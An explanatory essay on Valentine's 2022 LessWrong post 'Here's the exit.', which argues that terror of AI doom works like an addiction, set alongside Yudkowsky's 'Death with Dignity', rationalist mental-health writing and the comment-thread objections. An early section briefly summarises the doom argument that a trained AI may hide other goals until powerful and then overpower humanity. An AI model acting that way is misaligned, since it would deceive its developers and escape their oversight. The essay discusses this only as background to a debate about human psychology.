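# Valentine's "Here's the exit." and the dispute over fear of AI doom among rationalists

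## The mood on LessWrong in 2022 and where the post came from

"Here's the exit." is an essay that Valentine, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, published on the web forum LessWrong on 21 November 2022. Valentine wrote it for people terrified that AI will end the world, and tells them that an inner pain with other origins fuels their terror, that working on AI strategy can serve as a drug against that pain, and that they can stop. In the forum's archive, the essay has 115 points (the balance of readers' votes), 180 comments and five reviews, which are assessments that members write in a later year. Of the fifty posts listed from that evening to the early hours of 25 November, six have more points and none has more comments. The post with the next most comments has 97.

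The dispute that followed was about both whether advanced AI is dangerous and why some of the people who think so are so distressed about it. Answering the first question does not answer the second, because a person can be right about a danger and still be distressed for reasons that have little to do with it. Valentine wrote several times in the essay that he was not denying the risk from AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, created LessWrong, and his long series of essays on clear thinking, known as the Sequences, became its founding text. The forum's community, the rationalists, tries to improve its own reasoning, and much of it fears advanced AI. These two interests developed together. Anna Salamon, another founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, writes in *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles* (2020) that Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences after long thought about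 how a computer could form an accurate picture of the world, which led him to ask how he could do the same.

Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), works on the risk that AI will drive humanity extinct. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) ran workshops that turned parts of the Sequences into exercises for daily life, such as noticing what one really expects to happen rather than what one claims to believe. A fair number of participants later worked on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend, and partly credited the workshops. CFAR also ran some programmes to find promising people for MIRI, though most of its effort went elsewhere.

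Many rationalists expect AI doom, meaning that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. Their case begins with the claim that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a system could be far cleverer than any human and still pursue a goal that human life stands in the way of. Developers train AI systems by rewarding the behaviour they want, but a system that behaves well in training may turn out to have other goals once it is powerful and faces situations the training never covered. In 2022 nobody could reliably work out a system's intentions from the numbers inside it. Engineers in other fields learn from their failures, but a failure with a machine able to overpower humanity would allow no second attempt. Competition increases the danger, because a company that holds back may just lose ground to one that does not. Critics contest every step of this argument, and rationalists themselves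 give very different estimates of how likely doom is.

### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*. He wrote that humanity would neither solve the alignment problem nor try very hard to, and that MIRI had failed to solve it. He gave the best-known rival research programmes almost no chance. He also wrote that if the AI companies DeepMind and Anthropic both held back from building dangerous AI, Facebook's laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

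Yudkowsky thought the chance of survival was so close to zero that people would struggle to stay motivated by trying to raise it, since even doubling it would leave it close to zero. He suggested that they pursue a goal they could achieve, which was helping humanity die with slightly more dignity.

Yudkowsky measured "dignity" in humanity's log odds of survival, so each doubling of the odds adds one unit, or bit. A project that raises the chance of survival from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 roughly doubles the odds, from 1:999 to 2:998, and so adds about one bit, although the chance has risen by only a tenth of a percentage point. Raising the chance from 50 per cent to about 67 per cent also adds one bit, because the odds go from 1:1 to 2:1.

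The change of units affects how the work feels to the person doing it, and Yudkowsky presented it as a reframing above all "on an emotional level". When the effects of two projects are known, the same one is better in either unit, because log odds go up whenever the probability does.

Most of the post consists of questions and answers about how to behave when the outlook is this bad. Yudkowsky warned against saying "if that is true we are doomed anyway, so I may as well assume it is false". He argued that people who reason this way do it repeatedly, until they are planning for a world that does not exist. He ruled out desperate and unethical schemes because, he said, they would not work either. He told readers not to run through the streets wailing. He said anyone who had to break down should do it in the bedroom or with a trusted friend, because public panic leads others to associate belief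 in the danger with people who cannot control their emotions. He admitted he had burned himself out to some degree and was now trying a little less hard.

One of the post's imagined questioners asks whether it is wise to speak so plainly when fools might be driven to desperation. Yudkowsky replies that he tried for a long time not to panic people and that it didn't particularly work. So he foresaw that the post might harm some readers and judged open discussion worth the risk.

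The last question in the post is whether the whole thing is an April Fool's joke, and the first answer is "Why, of course!" Yudkowsky then calls it a preview of what he might need to say later, and tells the questioner to decide which world to live in by working out what is true. These answers left many readers unsure how seriously to take the post. A MIRI colleague then clarified that the title and the answer about April Fool's were jokes, and that the rest was an honest statement of Yudkowsky's views, with "0%" used loosely. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, both endorsed the clarification.

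The same clarification corrected readers who thought that MIRI had given up on reducing the risk, or that it required its researchers to think in terms of dying with dignity. Not all of MIRI's staff were as gloomy as its founder. In a survey a year earlier, five MIRI researchers had put the danger at 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 per cent. The gloom among MIRI's leaders was not new. In 2014 Soares had reportedly given humanity a 5 per cent chance of building sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. Even after the clarification, a commenter on Valentine's essay was "pretty sure" that "Death with Dignity" had been a joke.

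### How readers took it

The post drew more than 500 comments, some of them painful to read. One reader wrote that it had "literally brought me to tears" and asked for guidance on coping with the idea that humanity is doomed. This reader guessed, without data, that the same idea was badly hurting between 10 and 40 per cent of AI researchers. A climate activist replied that members of the climate movement had likewise become suicidally depressed and stopped functioning, and that the movement now had task forces and trainings to prevent this. In reply to the advice that one can face reality without feeling terrible, another reader said that they couldn't, and that they were going drinking.

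Other people found the post bracing. One said it had helped convince them to try to solve alignment themselves, after realising that the experts had no plan. Another had decided to reorient their life "somewhat radically". A third group accepted the danger but hated the attitude, which sounded to them like surrender. Ladish made the most careful version of that complaint in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. Ladish granted for the sake of argument that humanity was very likely doomed and that the right aim was to maximise the log odds of survival, but objected that "dying with dignity" was a demotivating and depressing way to pursue it. "Play to your outs" is a phrase from card games, where a losing player plays for the few cards that could still win.

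People who comment on a post like this are not a representative sample of its readers, so the thread cannot show how common each reaction was. But the same text crushed some commenters and energised others, and some of those who felt crushed asked for help with their state of mind as something separate from the technical problem.

Guidance on coping soon appeared on LessWrong. In *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom*, Ruby (2022) advised readers to think for themselves, be gentle with themselves and avoid rash or unilateral action. Ruby leaned towards Yudkowsky's view but reminded readers that there was no broad agreement on the probability of doom, and that some of those who disagreed had not posted lately. By April 2023 there was enough writing of this sort for a directory, *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*. It groups its entries on despair by whether they aim at wellbeing or at determination,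 and recommends starting with Ruby's guide.

Ruby returned to the subject three years later in *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025), recalling that a few events in April 2022 had made many people much more pessimistic. Ruby called the earlier advice fine but "not really a full answer". By then Ruby had a small daughter and did not know whether the girl would live to be a teenager. The closest comparison Ruby could find was having a terminally ill loved one, except that the threat was to everyone.

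### An older worry

This sort of distress became more visible in the spring of 2022, but people at CFAR had been seeing it for years. By January 2020 Salamon had talked with what she called "small hundreds" of people who were coming to take seriously the Singularity, the prospect that AI will transform the world beyond recognition. She guessed that this process is often more disruptive than losing a childhood religion.

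The examples are everyday ones. Someone who used to buy hot cocoa occasionally, when the money wasn't needed for anything important, starts to wonder whether buying it means not caring about the world. Someone else goes to the beach with friends because resting to prevent burnout is on their to-do list, but finds that they can no longer enjoy the afternoon and that their friends seem to be making meaningless noises. Mathematics for its own sake seems like a waste compared with anything labeled "AI risk," and day jobs come to seem pointless. Some people began to doubt whether honesty still mattered with so much at stake, or let whoever at MIRI seemed to know more make their career decisions.

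Salamon had three explanations. The first draws on the comparison with religion. Believers who lose their faith may for a while be unsure why they should get out of bed or care about their friends. Those things are still worth doing, but the old reasons depended on God, and finding new ones takes work. Something similar happens to people whose reasons for resting or telling the truth assumed an ordinary future. The second explanation is shock at the thought of one's own death and the death of everything one belongs to. Some people who told Salamon that AI risk was only abstract to them burst into tears at certain questions.

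Her third explanation concerned CFAR's own teaching. Salamon distinguished problems that teach a person to see more of the world from "reality-masking" ones, which teach the mind to hide things from itself. As a mathematics tutor, she had discovered that she was unconsciously training her students to act as though they understood her, which made it harder for her to tell whether they did. She suspected that CFAR had made a similar mistake. People arrive at a workshop with habits that protect them from nonsense, such as recoiling from odd groups, saying "I don't know", and pursuing several goals instead of staking everything on one. These habits also get in the way of thinking about AI, so an instructor who wants to help may weaken them and leave the student less protected against other bad ideas.

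This is one observer's impression of people who had sought out the subject or the workshops, with no comparison group. It still deserves some weight, because Salamon thought people should take AI seriously and had spent years helping them do so, which gave her little reason to exaggerate the harm. She thought practical help would relieve much of the disorientation, starting with conversations with people who had been through it, and she didn't treat it as evidence that the fear was mistaken.

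In 2021, a post called *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* started a harsher argument on LessWrong about mental breakdowns among people close to the two organisations. Some blamed the organisations' culture. Others blamed a separate circle that encouraged people to break free of ordinary society through gruelling conversations and psychedelic drugs. At least one person who had worked at CFAR did not recognise the workplace being described. The accounts contradict one another too much to settle the cause of the breakdowns.

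### Valentine's own history

Valentine had been at the centre of the rationalist community during these years. According to his LessWrong profile, he had been "actively trying to save the world for about a decade" when he helped found CFAR in 2012. In his 2022 essay, he dates "the peak of my hell in rationalist circles" to 2015 and 2016.

He remembered it as thrilling, too. Everything felt epic, and even how CFAR dealt with the garbage at its workshops seemed to affect whether humanity would survive the coming decades. At other times he collapsed into despair and wondered whether he was even relevant. He wrote that he did not know how to stop and more or less had to break down to do it, "all the way to a brush with severe depression and suicide". He also wrote that he had lost parts of his life he dearly wished he could get back.

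Valentine left CFAR in 2018, in his words "to seriously purify my mind & being". In 2020 he arrived at the essay's central idea, that dread of the world's ending had worked on him "like an addictive drug", and he tried to give it up all at once. He made this diagnosis of himself about four years after the period it chiefly explains. People often understand a bad time only once they are out of it, but they also tend to remember it in terms of whatever helped them. Valentine's published account offers no independent way to tell which happened here.

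Valentine kept writing for LessWrong after he left CFAR, and he published *We're already in AI takeoff* in March 2022, a little over three weeks before Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity". He admired how skillfully Yudkowsky had woven "terror and insight together", but disagreed with him about strategy. He also thought the post made the drama of AI doom more gripping, though he doubted that Yudkowsky had consciously intended this. Over the rest of the year he saw talk of AI on the forum become more frequent and darker, and he thought some readers must find it as unbearable as he once had. He wrote the essay for them, and told everyone else that they were free to object but that he did not want a debate about AI strategy.

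## Valentine's argument that fear of AI doom works like an addiction

Valentine gave the clearest statement of his argument in a comment rather than in the essay. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, had said he did not understand how seeing through the supposed illusion was related to healing trauma. Valentine replied that some people have a pain inside them and a mental habit built around the instruction "Distract from the pain." Because they cannot escape the pain, they project it outward and come to believe that every glimmer of it they notice is about something in the world. While this goes on, whatever they do about that thing is at least partly a way of staying distracted, and from the inside they cannot tell it apart from work on a real problem. The remedy, he argued, is to look at the pain directly. Once they can feel it without fleeing, nothing sustains the habit.

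In that comment Valentine was describing one type of person, but in the essay he wrote that anyone in terror of the end of the world must be living in "a kind of mental illusion". The narrower claim is easier to defend, because finding a terrified person with no hidden pain would not disprove it.

### Thinking as a drug

In Valentine's account, addiction starts when someone finds a sensation intolerable and discovers a way to bear it without dealing with its cause. Each time this works, they turn to it more automatically. His standard example is alcohol, which numbs the drinker and adds sensations such as dizziness, but doesn't address the feeling of inadequacy that may have led them to drink.

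Valentine wrote that the favourite drug among rationalists is "disembodiment via intense thinking", by which he meant strategising about AI, trying to model the whole situation, and being unable to leave the subject alone. He described a person who does these things to escape an inner pain as "basically drunk". He did not call the activities themselves bad, and thought someone else could do them sober.

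Thinking about AI would be easy to use as a drug. The problem is too big to finish thinking about, the thoughts are always available, and on LessWrong a person who thinks about AI a great deal is likely to earn respect. Friends may therefore miss the addiction, whereas a heavy drinker's friends usually notice something eventually.

Valentine called the pattern a game. He later explained that he was thinking of a virtual-reality game whose players have forgotten that they plugged themselves in, and that he had forgotten the word's technical meaning in game theory. In his account, fight-or-flight energy leads either to activation, which feels thrilling, or to collapse, which feels like despair. Players who feel thrilled have little reason to stop, while those in despair often don't know that there is anything they could stop doing.

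### Does the pain come from somewhere else?

Valentine's argument depends most on the claim that the pain is not really about AI. He supported it by comparing people's reactions to news of a shooting. Some are saddened and others fall apart, though all of them have heard about the same event in much the same way. He concluded that the difference lies mainly in the listeners, in what they take the news to mean and "what bits of hidden pain are ready to be activated".

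People who are equally convinced of AI doom do seem to differ in this way. Yudkowsky thought humanity's chance of survival was close to zero, but in *Eliezer’s Unteachable Methods of Sanity* he regards going mad as the world ends as a trope, a pattern that people pick up from stories and then force their lives into. He finds it too clichéd to act out. So a person can expect doom without panicking, and the expectation alone does not explain why others panic.

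Something else must help explain it, but hidden pain is only one possibility. Yudkowsky's remarks suggest that some people are following a script about how to behave at the end of the world. Listeners also differ in temperament, in how well they have been sleeping, and in whether they have small children. A commenter on Valentine's essay described two friends who spiralled into fear about the environment and who, the commenter thought, simply had an anxiety disorder. Worrying about the planet gave them a flattering explanation for feeling dreadful when their own lives were going well, and it kept them from seeing a doctor. This is close to what Valentine described, since the friends didn't treat their distress because they mistook its source, but it doesn't require an old emotional wound. The comparison with the shooting cannot show which explanation is right for a given person, and Valentine's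 main evidence for his own is that it fitted him.

Valentine also addressed people who look inward and find nothing. He wrote that a mind used to distraction will hide the source of its fear, and that people often go blank when they look for it. That may well happen, but it also means that a reader who searches honestly and finds no buried pain cannot show that there was none.

### How alarm spreads

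Valentine also thought that the pattern spreads from person to person, because someone acting out of alarm alarms the people around them, who then become more entangled in it too. He said this was what Buddhists should have meant by karma. On his LessWrong profile, he describes his present aim as something like "a fusion of game theory and Buddhist Tantra", and he switches between the two vocabularies with little warning.

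On a larger scale, the fear spreads through memes, which are ideas viewed as competing to be passed on. Suppose ten versions of the case for AI doom are circulating, and one frightens people in a way that keeps them reading and talking. After a year, most people will have heard that version, although nobody planned it. Valentine thought a story would spread especially well if the situation always looked just barely solvable and there were regular major setbacks. The hope keeps people working on the problem, and the setbacks keep them afraid.

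He had set out a much bolder version in March 2022, in "We're already in AI takeoff". Takeoff is the rationalists' word for the period in which AI rapidly becomes far more powerful than people. Valentine claimed that it had already begun, with the "AI" running on human minds. He argued that communism, the flat-Earth movement and QAnon were living things of a sort, made of memes, and that they were evolving on the internet in fierce competition for land, money, political power and, above all, minds. He called them hypercreatures, or egregores, an occult word for a being that arises from a group. One of his examples was the American income tax return, which is still a chore even though the technology to make it easy exists. Lobbying explains how that happens, but Valentine thought it a mistake to end the explanation with the lobbyists or the head of the company that sells the tax software,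 because anyone in that job who didn't serve the same interest would soon lose it.

Valentine therefore argued that if hypercreatures already govern how people coordinate, they will also govern what an AI ends up aligned to, because aligning an AI is a problem of coordination among very many people. He thought individuals could not solve a problem on that scale, but they could influence which ideas they give their minds to, and enough people doing so might produce a friendlier hypercreature. He gave the birth of science as an earlier example.

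Readers objected that the technical problem remains whatever people's state of mind. They said nobody knew how to make an AI system reliably pursue any chosen aim, and finding out might take a long time. One reader had noticed that people who talk about exotic kinds of rationality training tend to become self-absorbed, fight among themselves and achieve less. Valentine agreed, and said that watching this at CFAR was a major reason he had withdrawn from it. He added that he was describing a problem and had no research programme to propose. The reader still could not see why fighting hypercreatures was not just another distraction. Another reader questioned how selection could build anything intricate out of ideas, since they change so much faster than genes.

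One exchange under that post supports the later argument better than the talk of living memes does. A reader pointed out that superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, read a great deal of news and do not seem harmed by it. Valentine liked the example. He said that forecasters find out whether they were right, much as a basketball player can see whether the ball went in, and that this protects them. Someone who spends years on AI strategy gets far less such correction, so a habit of thinking that relieves dread but achieves nothing could go unnoticed for a long time.

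The argument in "Here's the exit." works without hypercreatures, or living memes. Valentine knew that many readers would balk at the idea and offered a substitute, in which the body's fight-or-flight response powers a game called "OMG AI risk is real!!!" Readers who doubt that memes are alive can still accept that frightened people frighten others and that gripping stories spread further than dull ones.

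### What Valentine granted about AI, and what he denied

Valentine wrote that the standard arguments, such as the one about competing companies and the one about intelligence and goals varying independently, "might very well be perfectly correct". He said there is a real problem and something to do about it, but he denied that LessWrong is collectively trying to do it. Members sincerely believe they are working on the danger, but in his view their collective activity mainly keeps the game going.

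The reason a person holds a belief is not, by itself, evidence against it. Someone who checks the stove five times a night because of an anxious childhood may still have a gas leak. But the reason does affect how much weight other people should give to that person's opinion. Suppose an observer puts the chance of AI doom at 20 per cent, then learns that a clever friend is convinced of it. If the friend would be three times as likely to believe this in a world where it was true, the odds go from 1:4 to 3:4, and the observer should move to about 43 per cent. If the friend's private dread would have produced the same conviction in either world, the observer should stay at 20 per cent. Where Valentine's diagnosis is correct, it therefore removes one reason to believe in doom without giving any reason to disbelieve in it or weakening the arguments themselves.

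Valentine's two posts illustrate this. In March he wrote that hypercreatures numb people's minds and make them use their intelligence to dismiss the arguments for AI risk. In November he wrote that the people in a meme's grip were those who could not stop thinking about AI risk. Both claims could be true of different people, but if the same mechanism can produce either belief, its existence doesn't show which belief is correct.

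He did not always keep to this division. Near the end of the essay he told readers that AI in particular looks like such a threat to them because they are very clever and are "projecting your inner hell onto the external world". But if the arguments may be perfectly correct, they are reason enough for AI to look threatening. The remark fits the rest of the essay only if Valentine was explaining why AI feels so unbearable rather than why people judge it dangerous.

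### Why he thought frightened people cannot help

Valentine also argued that people cannot meaningfully help with AI until they are sober, and that their efforts before then will probably make matters worse. His example of such harm was FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that had gone bankrupt ten days before he published. He did not explain how alarm had led to the collapse. In March, one of his critics had named FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, as someone who contributed to AI safety by sticking to practical questions and not worrying about memes. The collapse undermined that example as well.

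Ngo thought this conclusion was far too absolute, and when he questioned it, Valentine made it more precise. Valentine said people didn't need to heal all their traumas before working on AI, and he doubted that the idea was even coherent. But for the type of person he had in mind, there was "basically no point" in the work until they had dissolved this particular structure. He allowed an exception for someone who became so aware of the habit that they could notice it starting and reliably stop it from taking control, though he thought facing the pain would be easier for most people.

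The premises do not support so strong a conclusion. In the same exchange, Valentine claimed only that such a person's efforts are "at least partly" in service of distraction. A surgeon who took up medicine to get away from an unhappy family can still remove an appendix. Mixed motives matter little in a proof or a repeatable experiment, because other people can easily check the work, but they could seriously damage decisions about what humanity should do about AI, where a mistake may take decades to discover. Valentine's claim is therefore most plausible for strategy, the activity he named as the drug.

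### A test using the body

Valentine argued that readers cannot see through the illusion by inspecting their thoughts, because their thoughts sustain it. He offered a test that uses the body instead. If a person's emergency systems are running but their survival does not depend on what they do within minutes, they are not perceiving reality accurately. A few lines later, he told people who were stressed about AI and the end of the world, "Y'all are hallucinating." He added that they might still be right about the future, but were mistaken about where they were at that moment, which was probably in a chair, looking at a screen.

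One commenter replied with a puzzle. A person locked in a room will die of thirst in a few days. The door has a five-digit combination lock. Trying all 100,000 combinations at one per second would take almost 28 hours, and finding the right one would take about 14 hours on average. No particular minute matters, because a prisoner with three days could waste the first 40 hours and still be certain of getting out. Yet the danger is real and close, and the prisoner will die if they do nothing.

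Another reader defended Valentine, arguing that he meant physical emergency systems, such as the pounding heart that prepares an animal to fight or run. The prisoner is in real danger but can't fight it or run from it. The best state for working through 100,000 combinations is a steady, determined one, and panic would get in the way.

That reply saves the practical half of the test but not the claim about perception. A frantic prisoner will skip numbers and lose count, and a racing heart is even less useful to somebody worrying about what AI may do in ten years. Yet the frantic prisoner knows that the door is locked and that people die of thirst. One could say that the prisoner's body is reacting as if to an attacker who isn't there, but then "misperceiving reality" means only that the reaction does not suit the task. That gives no reason to suspect the prisoner's beliefs about the room or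 to think that the fear began somewhere else.

Valentine's own earlier writing raises a similar difficulty. In March he described the dread a patient feels when a doctor walks in with bad news, and called it "a kind of intimate knowing". The patient had always known that people die, and now knows that they will die themselves. Such a patient may have months to live, and nothing they do in the next few minutes will save them. If their heart pounds, they fail the November test just when, by the March account, they see their situation most clearly. Valentine could answer that dread and fight-or-flight are different states, but that answer is harder to give because, in the November essay, raised blood pressure or quickened breath is enough to fail the test.

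Valentine later gave a more careful version in reply to a reader who asked whether stress makes people worse at AI research. He said this was not quite his claim. He argued that delusion makes the work useless, and that strong, recurring arousal over something that calls for no immediate physical action is one sign of delusion. Anyone can measure the arousal with a cheap skin-conductance meter. But he admitted that he had no good way to establish that a given worry was unrelated to immediate action, or to measure whether someone's efforts had on balance made AI safer. Without a way to measure that effect on safety, nobody can check his central claim about usefulness.

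The test is still useful as a rule of thumb. The same reader went into full fight-or-flight when they first read "Death with Dignity", and picked out this sentence as the one they wished they had known then.

### Getting sober

Valentine's advice is modest compared with the theory. When thoughts about AI come up again, Valentine suggests that readers pause, breathe for a few seconds, feel what is happening in their body, and then carry on with what they were doing. They should notice that they are looking at a screen, that they are breathing, and that they can feel their feet if they try. They should repeat this many times, without adding a story about what the sensations mean. Valentine says they eventually have to be willing to feel, physically, that they are terrified.

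Valentine insisted that people do this kindly and in small doses, though he himself had tried to quit all at once. He warned that it was slow and told them to expect withdrawal, in which the feeling they have been avoiding gets stronger for a while and they are tempted to return to the old habit. In the comments, he defined sobriety as facing that feeling until the temptation to escape it dies away, so merely giving up reading about AI is not enough. He hoped that people who became sober would then come back and help, and wrote that the world needed them.

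Valentine referred readers to Irene Lyon for further guidance. She teaches a form of "trauma processing" and has put much of her material on YouTube for free. He placed her in the same line as Gabor Maté and Peter Levine. Maté, a Canadian physician, supplies the argument's theory of addiction. Levine, an American therapist, developed Somatic Experiencing, a treatment that closely resembles Valentine's advice. The therapist helps a client attend to bodily sensations connected with a trauma, a little at a time, so that the client is never overwhelmed.

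In *What is Addiction?*, Maté describes all addictions as attempts to soothe pain, and says that the first question is "not why the addiction but why the pain". Much of his experience comes from severely addicted people in Vancouver's Downtown Eastside, who have often suffered terribly and may be a poor guide to why someone else cannot stop reading a web forum. A commenter on Valentine's essay doubted that addiction needs an intolerable feeling, and thought it was mostly habits and feedback loops, sometimes with physical dependence. Harvard Health's *What is addiction?* lies between the two. It reports that clinicians and scientists no longer think addiction is only about pleasure, and that they think many people are escaping physical or emotional discomfort, but it still counts sensation-seeking as one of the roots of addiction, alongside self-medication.

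Valentine remembered his own years of fear as epic and often thrilling, so even he seems to have been doing more than fleeing pain. Someone who keeps returning to AI doom because it is exciting, or because it has become an evening habit, may find no buried terror however patiently they follow his advice to pay attention to their feet. Changing what they do in the evenings might help them more.

The evidence on Levine's method is encouraging but thin. Brom and colleagues (2017), in *Somatic Experiencing for Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*, ran a randomised trial with 63 people who had the disorder. They gave 33 people 15 weekly sessions and put 30 on a waiting list. Treatment reduced the severity of post-traumatic symptoms by roughly 0.9 to 1.3 standard deviations, a large effect, and also reduced depression. But people on the waiting list got no attention, so the trial cannot separate the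 effect of Levine's technique from the effect of seeing a sympathetic therapist every week. Kuhfuß and colleagues (2021) reviewed 16 studies in *Somatic experiencing – effectiveness and key factors of a body-oriented trauma therapy*. They reported preliminary evidence of benefit and mixed study quality, and called for better trials.

The patients in Brom's trial had a diagnosed disorder and saw a trained therapist in person, while Valentine's readers had a fear about the future and some videos. Even a good trial among people afraid of AI would not settle his main claim, because a treatment can work when its theory of the cause is wrong. A sleeping pill, for example, may help someone who is awake because a neighbour's dog is barking.

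## The objections in the comments and Valentine's replies

Many of the essay's critics agreed with much of it. gjm, a LessWrong member, thought it very plausible that some people's terror of AI comes from a pain unrelated to AI, and that many on the forum would benefit from paying more attention to their bodies. If Valentine had said only that, and explained how readers could tell whether it applied to them, gjm would have called the post very valuable. But Valentine made his claims about everyone who was terrified, and about LessWrong as a whole.

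### Everyone, or some people?

Another commenter told Valentine it would be more graceful to admit that people may have more than one reason for being terrified. The commenter argued that writing "many people" or even "most people" would have avoided a lot of the pushback without harming his message.

Others offered themselves as counterexamples. One was sure that many people had the inner experience Valentine described, but said their own was nothing like it, "Not even a little", and that they still expected AI to wipe out humanity. A second agreed, adding that saving the world had never appealed to them as a story. They would rather build new things, and were disappointed that reality didn't match their taste in stories. A third voted strongly against the essay, saying they just wanted to keep the people they loved from dying and saw no game or addiction in that. A fourth worried that they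 weren't freaking out enough. When they tried picturing the end of the world to check whether they really believed in it, they felt something closer to calm sadness than to panic.

These reports weaken the essay less than they seem to, because Valentine's sweeping claim is about people in terror and doesn't cover people who expect doom calmly. The reports do count against his claim about the forum, since members who think about AI without distress are presumably not doing it to keep a shared alarm going. But Valentine said only that LessWrong is not "collectively" addressing the problem, and he never said how many calm members would disprove that.

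A better counterexample would be someone who was terrified and had no older pain to flee. One commenter came close. They had understood at the age of five what death meant, and for about five years they were at times incapacitated by the certain doom of everyone they cared for and, eventually, of the universe. They distracted themselves from it, as Valentine would predict, but no forum had frightened them, nothing about it felt epic, and the pain came from what they were thinking about. They escaped mostly by learning to choose not to think about it. Their view of this habit was now nearly the reverse of Valentine's. They suspected that not feeling the danger made them worse at thinking about AI, because people who really feel that their lives are in danger don't let themselves waste effort.

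Another reader had spent their teens and twenties dreading nuclear war and environmental collapse, and over a decade or two came to accept that the underlying fear was of their own death. Valentine said he recognised a fair bit of this. He had grown up believing he would live forever, "became mortal" at 32, and spent a few years in what he called "nihilistic materialist hell". This complicates his claim that the pain has nothing to do with AI. If the hidden pain is a fear of death, it is partly about AI, because AI doom includes the prediction that the person thinking about it will die.

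One commenter accepted that Valentine had been caught in an addictive game of fear, but asked, "do you think I was?" They wanted a way to tell who was caught in it and who wasn't. A faster heartbeat at the thought of AI would not settle the question, they said, but Valentine could probably list a dozen such signs, and readers could report which ones applied to them. Another commenter pointed to the people Salamon had described, but her explanations of their distress don't require a buried pain.

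Valentine's general answer was that he had written for people who were trapped and wanted a way out, not to present a rigorous theory. He told TekhneMakre, another critic, that pointing out the essay's shortcomings was correct by the forum's norms, but that for this piece he did not care. TekhneMakre replied that he could at least have said at the top whom he was addressing. Valentine agreed that this might have been a good idea, since it could have filtered readers early and helped the rest "relax a bit more". TekhneMakre objected to that wording too, because it blamed the critics' nerves rather than the post.

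The critics were right that the post should have said who it was for, and Valentine came close to conceding this. A sentence identifying the intended reader would have removed gjm's main complaint without changing the advice.

### Must people see through the illusion first?

Ngo rejected the choice between getting sober and staying drunk. He argued that people can do good work while they gradually come to terms with their feelings, and he expected that people partway through that process had done almost all the important work in history. He did think that decisions driven by deep fear are often very counterproductive, and that many rationalists live in a state of alarm that spoils their long-term judgement. He also liked the advice about noticing the body, which had helped him get over his annoyance while reading the essay.

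Ngo thought this was truer of concrete research than of high-level strategy. He agreed that rationalists spend far too much time on strategy, and accepted some of Valentine's reasons for it. His remedy was to pick a few concrete areas and make progress in them instead of trying to track everything that might matter, which a worried researcher could do without calming down first. For instance, he thought speeding up AI development was probably bad, but that in all but the biggest cases people would do better to put their energy into something with a more direct effect.

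He also warned that "process your trauma first" could become a harmful meme. Like the belief that one must control every variable for AI to go well, it puts one task ahead of everything else and requires full attention to it. He still thought most rationalists would benefit from a push to deal with their trauma. Another reader, citing their own mistakes and those of several friends, said that trauma work can paralyse a person as thoroughly as AI risk can.

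Valentine at first called this irrelevant to his point, then agreed that it happens. He said that general work on one's traumas might or might not help an alcoholic stop drinking, and that people do get lost in navel-gazing. But if they aim the work at the addiction itself, he said, "the addiction basically doesn't stand a chance". He gave no evidence for this, and the claim is hard to use because people learn that they have aimed correctly only when the urge goes away. If it doesn't, the natural conclusion is that they should look harder, which is how the reader's friends got stuck.

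Valentine thought Ngo had unintentionally made a straw man of his view, because Valentine was asking people to face only the pain behind their fixation on AI. He said the fear was real but fuelled an illusion. He found it almost tautological that people who don't see through an illusion "can't consciously participate in reality". Ngo edited his comment to say that he also disagreed with the narrower version.

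Even if it is one, it doesn't follow that what such people do is useless or harmful. By the end, Ngo and Valentine agreed that people can do good work before they are fully healed, and Valentine wondered whether they disagreed at all. But he still held that people who cannot notice their own alarm steering them are "much more likely to create harm than good", while Ngo saw no threshold that a person has to cross before being useful. They didn't settle the question, since Ngo's appeal to history was a guess and Valentine's threshold rested largely on his own experience.

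Valentine accepted that his advice might have a downside. He thought it worth letting some potential Olympic athletes fall short if people in general gained more "psychic breathing room", which he called the main hope for dealing with the real problem. One reader found this the most surprising of Valentine's claims. The reader wavered between 20 and 80 per cent agreement while thinking about it, and asked for a post that argued for it in a different style. On 31 December 2022, Valentine published a long post called *Slack matters more than any outcome*.

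### Did the essay manipulate its readers?

In a mild first comment, TekhneMakre said that many people should hear the message but that Valentine had committed the typical mind fallacy, assuming that other people's minds work like one's own. After Valentine asked whom this was supposed to help, TekhneMakre made the more serious charge that Valentine wrote "in a gaslighty way". TekhneMakre meant disarming readers' critical responses so that they accept a frame, a way of describing a situation that settles in advance what counts as relevant. This is more specific than the usual meaning of gaslighting, making people doubt their own perceptions. TekhneMakre could see why someone might do this to a person already caught in a harmful story, but thought it risked forcing another story on them.

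Valentine denied it, saying he didn't care whether anyone accepted his frame and was showing it to people willing to try it on. He thought many on the forum were "bizarrely terrified of frames" and should learn to wear shoes instead of asking everyone to pave the world in leather. TekhneMakre told other readers that the denial was probably untrue.

Duncan Sabien, in *All of Duncan Sabien (Deactivated)'s Comments + Replies*, the forum's archive of his remarks, made the most detailed case. Sabien, who had rewritten CFAR's handbook, thought that many LessWrong readers needed the central message, and even that it needed to come as a shock. His complaint was that readers had to swallow so much else with it, and he went through the essay phrase by phrase:

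- Valentine opens by saying that there is a game which it is rude to name. To Sabien this was a cheap way of looking brave, like a radio host who announces that people get punished for saying something and then says it for twenty minutes unpunished.
- Valentine says he respects people's right to keep playing, which takes for granted that they are playing.
- He praises Yudkowsky's skill at weaving terror and insight together, and so places himself above the scene as its judge.
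- He explains a point again in case it was too opaque for the reader "just yet", which suggests that anyone who disagrees simply hasn't caught up.

Sabien was especially tired of people who discover they have been making a mistake for years and assume everyone else is making it too. He compared them to a colour-blind person who cannot tell that there are colours they don't see.

Some of these examples are weaker than others, since praise for Yudkowsky may just be praise and a reader cannot tell Valentine's motives from the text. The charge that the essay dismisses counterevidence in advance is much stronger, because the text supports it. Near the end, Valentine imagines a reader asking about the real AI problem. He replies that the need to have this answered comes from the addiction, and calls that "a complete answer". Nobody can object successfully if objecting is treated as a symptom. One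 of his supporters extended this reasoning to the essay's critics, writing that virtually all the objectors except Sabien were playing the game and that this justified the forceful tone.

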